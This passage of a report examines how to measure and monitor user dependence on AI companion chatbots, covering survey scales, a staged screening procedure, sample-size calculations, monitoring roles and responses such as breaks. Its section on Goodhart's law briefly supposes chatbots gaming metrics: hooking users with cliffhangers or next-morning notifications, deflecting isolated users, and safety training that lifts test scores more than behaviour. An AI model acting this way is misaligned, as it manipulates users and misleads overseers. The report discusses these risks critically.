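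Scales also often measure something other than what their users intend. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and compared each study's definition of the problem with the questions it used. Six studies were meant to examine emotional dependence, but only one used questions that mainly measured it. Four of the others measured addictive behaviour, and one could not be classified. One study in the review took seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

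These differences make estimates of dependence almost impossible to compare. In research that Vasiliu reviews, 17% of a large group of Chinese adolescents showed AI dependence in a first survey and 24% after a school term, while a study in Zimbabwe found addictive patterns in 33% of 248 undergraduates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. The student rates are more than a hundred times higher, but actual dependence is unlikely to differ by that much, since the surveys and OpenAI's classifiers measured different things.

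A high dependence score can also mean that someone was already struggling. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a study of adolescents in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Some of those teenagers may have been using AI to cope. Treating their scores as evidence of harm could lead a provider to take away something that was helping.

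The LLM-D12 avoids part of this problem by measuring reliance on AI for tasks separately from reliance on it for a relationship. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) also states that dependency measured this way does not by itself imply dysfunction. The most useful questions on any scale for monitoring are probably those about failed attempts to cut down and neglected activities, asked of the same person several times. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* warns that scales adapted from those for older technologies may still overlook problems specific to AI, such as trusting an answer because it is fluent.

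### A staged procedure

No published system seems to combine these measures into a test for extraction. One way to do so would be to start with cheap measures that produce many false alarms and reserve expensive tests for the users who remain:

1. **Screen for change within a person.** Each month, the provider compares a user's hours, spending and overreliance behaviours with that user's own first three months. It flags people for whom at least two have risen by more than their normal monthly variation. Someone who has always talked for two hours a day would not trigger this screen.
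2. **Ask the user.** The provider sends flagged users a few questions outside the conversation and in its own name, not the character's. Is this more time or money than you want to spend? Do you enjoy it as much as you used to? Do you see people less? If you were starting again, would you do the same? If the user is content and reports no loss, the process stops for several months.
3. **Test the cause.** With users' consent, the provider switches off a suspect feature, such as daily rewards or emotional sales appeals, for a random half of the remaining group. Alternatively, it offers everyone in the group a voluntary break and lets chance decide whether each person's break starts now or in four weeks.

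Messages about suicide should bypass all three stages and trigger an immediate response.

The screen would flag Ines because her monthly hours and spending both rose by half over a year, even though the provider's price increase caused the whole rise in spending. If she replied that her mother was dying and the app helped her through the nights, the process would stop. If she replied that she had meant to keep to 20 hours and that she missed her colleagues, the provider could offer her a limit or a break and invite her to join a test.

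The last stage needs a comparison group because people are flagged in unusual months, and many would return to their normal habits without any help (regression to the mean). If a provider warned every flagged user and then reported that their use had fallen, it might be taking credit for a change that would have happened anyway. Starting breaks on random dates solves this without refusing anyone a break, because people still waiting serve as the comparison group.

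The first two stages also make the third much smaller. Suppose an app has 100,000 users and one feature lowers the well-being of 5% of them by half a standard deviation. The screen catches 70% of the affected users and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of the users flagged, the questions then keep 70% of those who are affected and 20% of those who aren't.

| | Affected users | Other users | Share affected |
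|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| After the screen | 3,500 | 9,500 | 27% |
| After the questions | 2,450 | 1,900 | 56% |

Across all users, the average harm is 0.025 standard deviations, and a test that removed the feature would need about 25,000 people per group to detect it. Among users who remain after the screening questions, the average harm is 0.28, and about 200 people per group would be enough. The accuracy figures for the screen are invented, and a real one might do worse. The result would also apply only to people selected this way, so the provider could not use it to estimate harm among all users.

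### How many people a test needs

Effects on users in general are likely to be small. A realistic target is the 0.06 standard deviation difference in emotional health that Kirk and colleagues found between their two conversation topics, which is about enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 48th.

A common standard for planning a trial is 80% power with a 5% two-sided test. Eighty per cent power means that if the difference is real, 80 of every 100 such trials would detect it. The 5% test means that if there is no difference, five of every 100 would report one by chance. The number of people needed in each group is then:

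n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For a difference of 0.06, the calculation runs as follows:

1. 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, and its square is about 7.85.
2. Doubling this gives 15.7.
3. The square of 0.06 is 0.0036, and 15.7 ÷ 0.0036 is about 4,360.

A trial would therefore need about 4,360 people per group, or 8,720 in total. Because the formula squares d, detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

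Measuring people before the trial reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation in final scores was there at the start. If the initial and final scores have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to about 1,570 per group. The margin of error Kirk and colleagues report implies a correlation of roughly that size. With about 1,000 people on each side of the comparison, their trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.06.

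Most academic budgets can't cover tests of this size. Zhao and colleagues planned their experiment to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and they screened 7,900 people to recruit 625. At the same rate, recruiting 8,720 people would mean screening about 110,000. Paying participants alone would cost roughly $570,000, or about $200,000 if baseline scores reduced the sample as much as in the example above.

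Small developers could not run a conclusive test, whatever their budget, because they have too few users. Even if all of Seewa AI's nearly 400 users had taken part, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more.

A large provider has plenty of users but would have to survey them about their well-being. If 5% replied, it would need to survey about 174,000 people to get 8,720 answers, which is less than 1% of users for an app with 20 million. The people who reply may differ from those who don't, and if the feature affects who replies, respondents with the feature will no longer be comparable to those without it.

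Large companies already run A/B tests, and adding a few questions a month later about loneliness, regret and time with friends would cost little compared with building a test from scratch. This puts them in the best position to discover whether a feature harms users, but they also profit from the feature, and no law in the countries and states discussed so far clearly requires them to run such a test or publish the result.

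### Who should do the monitoring

Four kinds of monitor could use these metrics, and each lacks something the others have.

| Monitor | Can observe | Cannot observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Conversations, payments, notifications and feature tests | Life offline and use of other apps | It may profit from what it is looking for |
| Outside auditor | How the product treats test accounts | What happens to real users | The provider may recognise the test accounts |
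| Researchers with donated data | Real conversations, linked to survey answers | People who do not donate, and usually payments | Small and self-selected samples |
| The user | Their own goals, friends, sleep and total AI use | Other users, and what the provider is testing | Slow losses are easy to miss or excuse |

Only the provider can randomise a feature inside its own app. Outsiders can randomise whether people use the app at all, as Zhao and colleagues did with a browser extension, but this cannot show which feature is responsible for any effect. It also depends on participants following instructions. Among those who completed the experiment, 81% of people asked to stay off AI for two weeks fully complied, compared with 92% of those asked to stay off for one day.

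Donated conversations are best for developing new measures. Researchers can read them closely and compare them with what the donor says elsewhere, which a provider's automated system may never do. They are much less useful for estimating how common a problem is, because someone who is ashamed of a relationship with an AI is unlikely to donate the transcripts.

Users can monitor their own use without anyone's permission, and they have information that everyone else lacks. Before starting, a user could write down how many hours and dollars a month seem reasonable, what they hope to gain and how often they see friends, then reread the note every three months. This costs nothing and exposes no data. Comparing the note with their current habits would not prove that the app had caused a change, and a user who has grown attached might revise the plan, but the original note would still show what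 they first wanted.

In a workable arrangement, the provider would run the randomised tests and calculate the metrics. An outside auditor would check the calculations and survey a random sample of current and former users that the provider had not chosen. The auditor could do most of this without reading any conversations.

### When a metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people are rewarded for improving it. Suppose a regulator fined companies whose users kept sending messages after saying goodbye. A company could train its chatbot to accept goodbyes politely, but use cliffhangers earlier in the conversation or send them as notifications the next morning. The metric would fall almost to zero while users spent just as long in the app.

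If a company tries hundreds of small changes and keeps those that lower the metric without lowering revenue, it will tend to find changes that move the pressure somewhere the metric does not measure, even if nobody intends it. The safety examples that Williams and colleagues added to a model's training had a similar effect, improving its test scores more than its behaviour.

Some metrics are safer targets than others. A provider that shortens its cancellation process helps its users whatever its motive, because easy cancellation is itself a benefit. Overreliance behaviours are much riskier to target because they are symptoms. A chatbot trained to reduce them might learn to change the subject whenever a user wrote that they had no other friends. The user would still be isolated, and the provider would have lost its best chance of noticing this.

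One safeguard is to keep monitoring metrics out of training and product decisions. Another is to pair each metric with a second that would worsen if the company gamed the first. For example, messages sent after a goodbye could be paired with notifications opened in the next 24 hours. An auditor could also change some of the survey questions each year without telling the company in advance, but then honest providers would not know exactly what they had to achieve.

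### Reminders, breaks and other responses

The mildest responses do almost no harm if a flag was wrong. One is a monthly summary that shows a user's hours and spending beside what they had planned. Another is an optional limit, like the one that reduced social media use in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song.

Changes to the chatbot's replies are slightly more intrusive. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when a user repeatedly defers to the chatbot, it could offer several possibilities instead of one authoritative answer. If the user begins to treat it as their only source of support, it could encourage them to consider other sources. These ideas are sensible but untested, and a user might find them patronising or feel rejected.

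Feature changes are better when the product is the problem. If a test shows that emotional sales appeals cause purchases people regret, the provider can remove the appeals for everyone without labeling anyone as dependent, and users who were doing well lose very little.

The case for reminding users that a chatbot is not human is weak, though such reminders are popular with lawmakers. In a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that constant reminders could add to the distress of people who are already isolated. Laestadius said in The Independent that current evidence does not support the idea that reminders prevent attachment. Campos-Castillo added that some people confide in chatbots because a machine will not judge or tease them, so a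 reminder might not discourage them.

This is an argument, and no published trial seems to have measured whether repeated reminders reduce dependence. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. A large provider could easily run one by showing different wordings to random groups of adults. Break reminders during long sessions need the same test, since companies and lawmakers have adopted them without published evidence that they work.

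The evidence for actual breaks is better, at least for people who use AI mainly for work. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a two-week break slightly reduced loneliness. In participants' comments about their social lives during the break, 42% described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed results. Zhao and colleagues consider AI too useful to recommend giving it up as a remedy, and would rather see assistants that help people work and talk with each other.

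Those participants had volunteered, were paid and knew when the break would end. The distress that Do and colleagues found after platform changes suggests that a companion user who loses access without warning is in a very different position. Do and colleagues say a disruption may be riskier when it removes more of the relationship, when users are more vulnerable, when the company explains it poorly, and when it gives little help with the transition. In an experiment they cite, warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those who were more attached.

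A provider should therefore let users choose whether to take a break, agree with them on its length in advance, and keep the conversation history intact. If it has to remove a character or feature permanently, it should give notice and let users save their conversations.

A smaller change to the relationship may sometimes be enough. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the five with two non-romantic characters who resembled caring sisters. His condition gradually improved over the next ten days, and he did not have to give up the company altogether. One case cannot show that the change caused the improvement.
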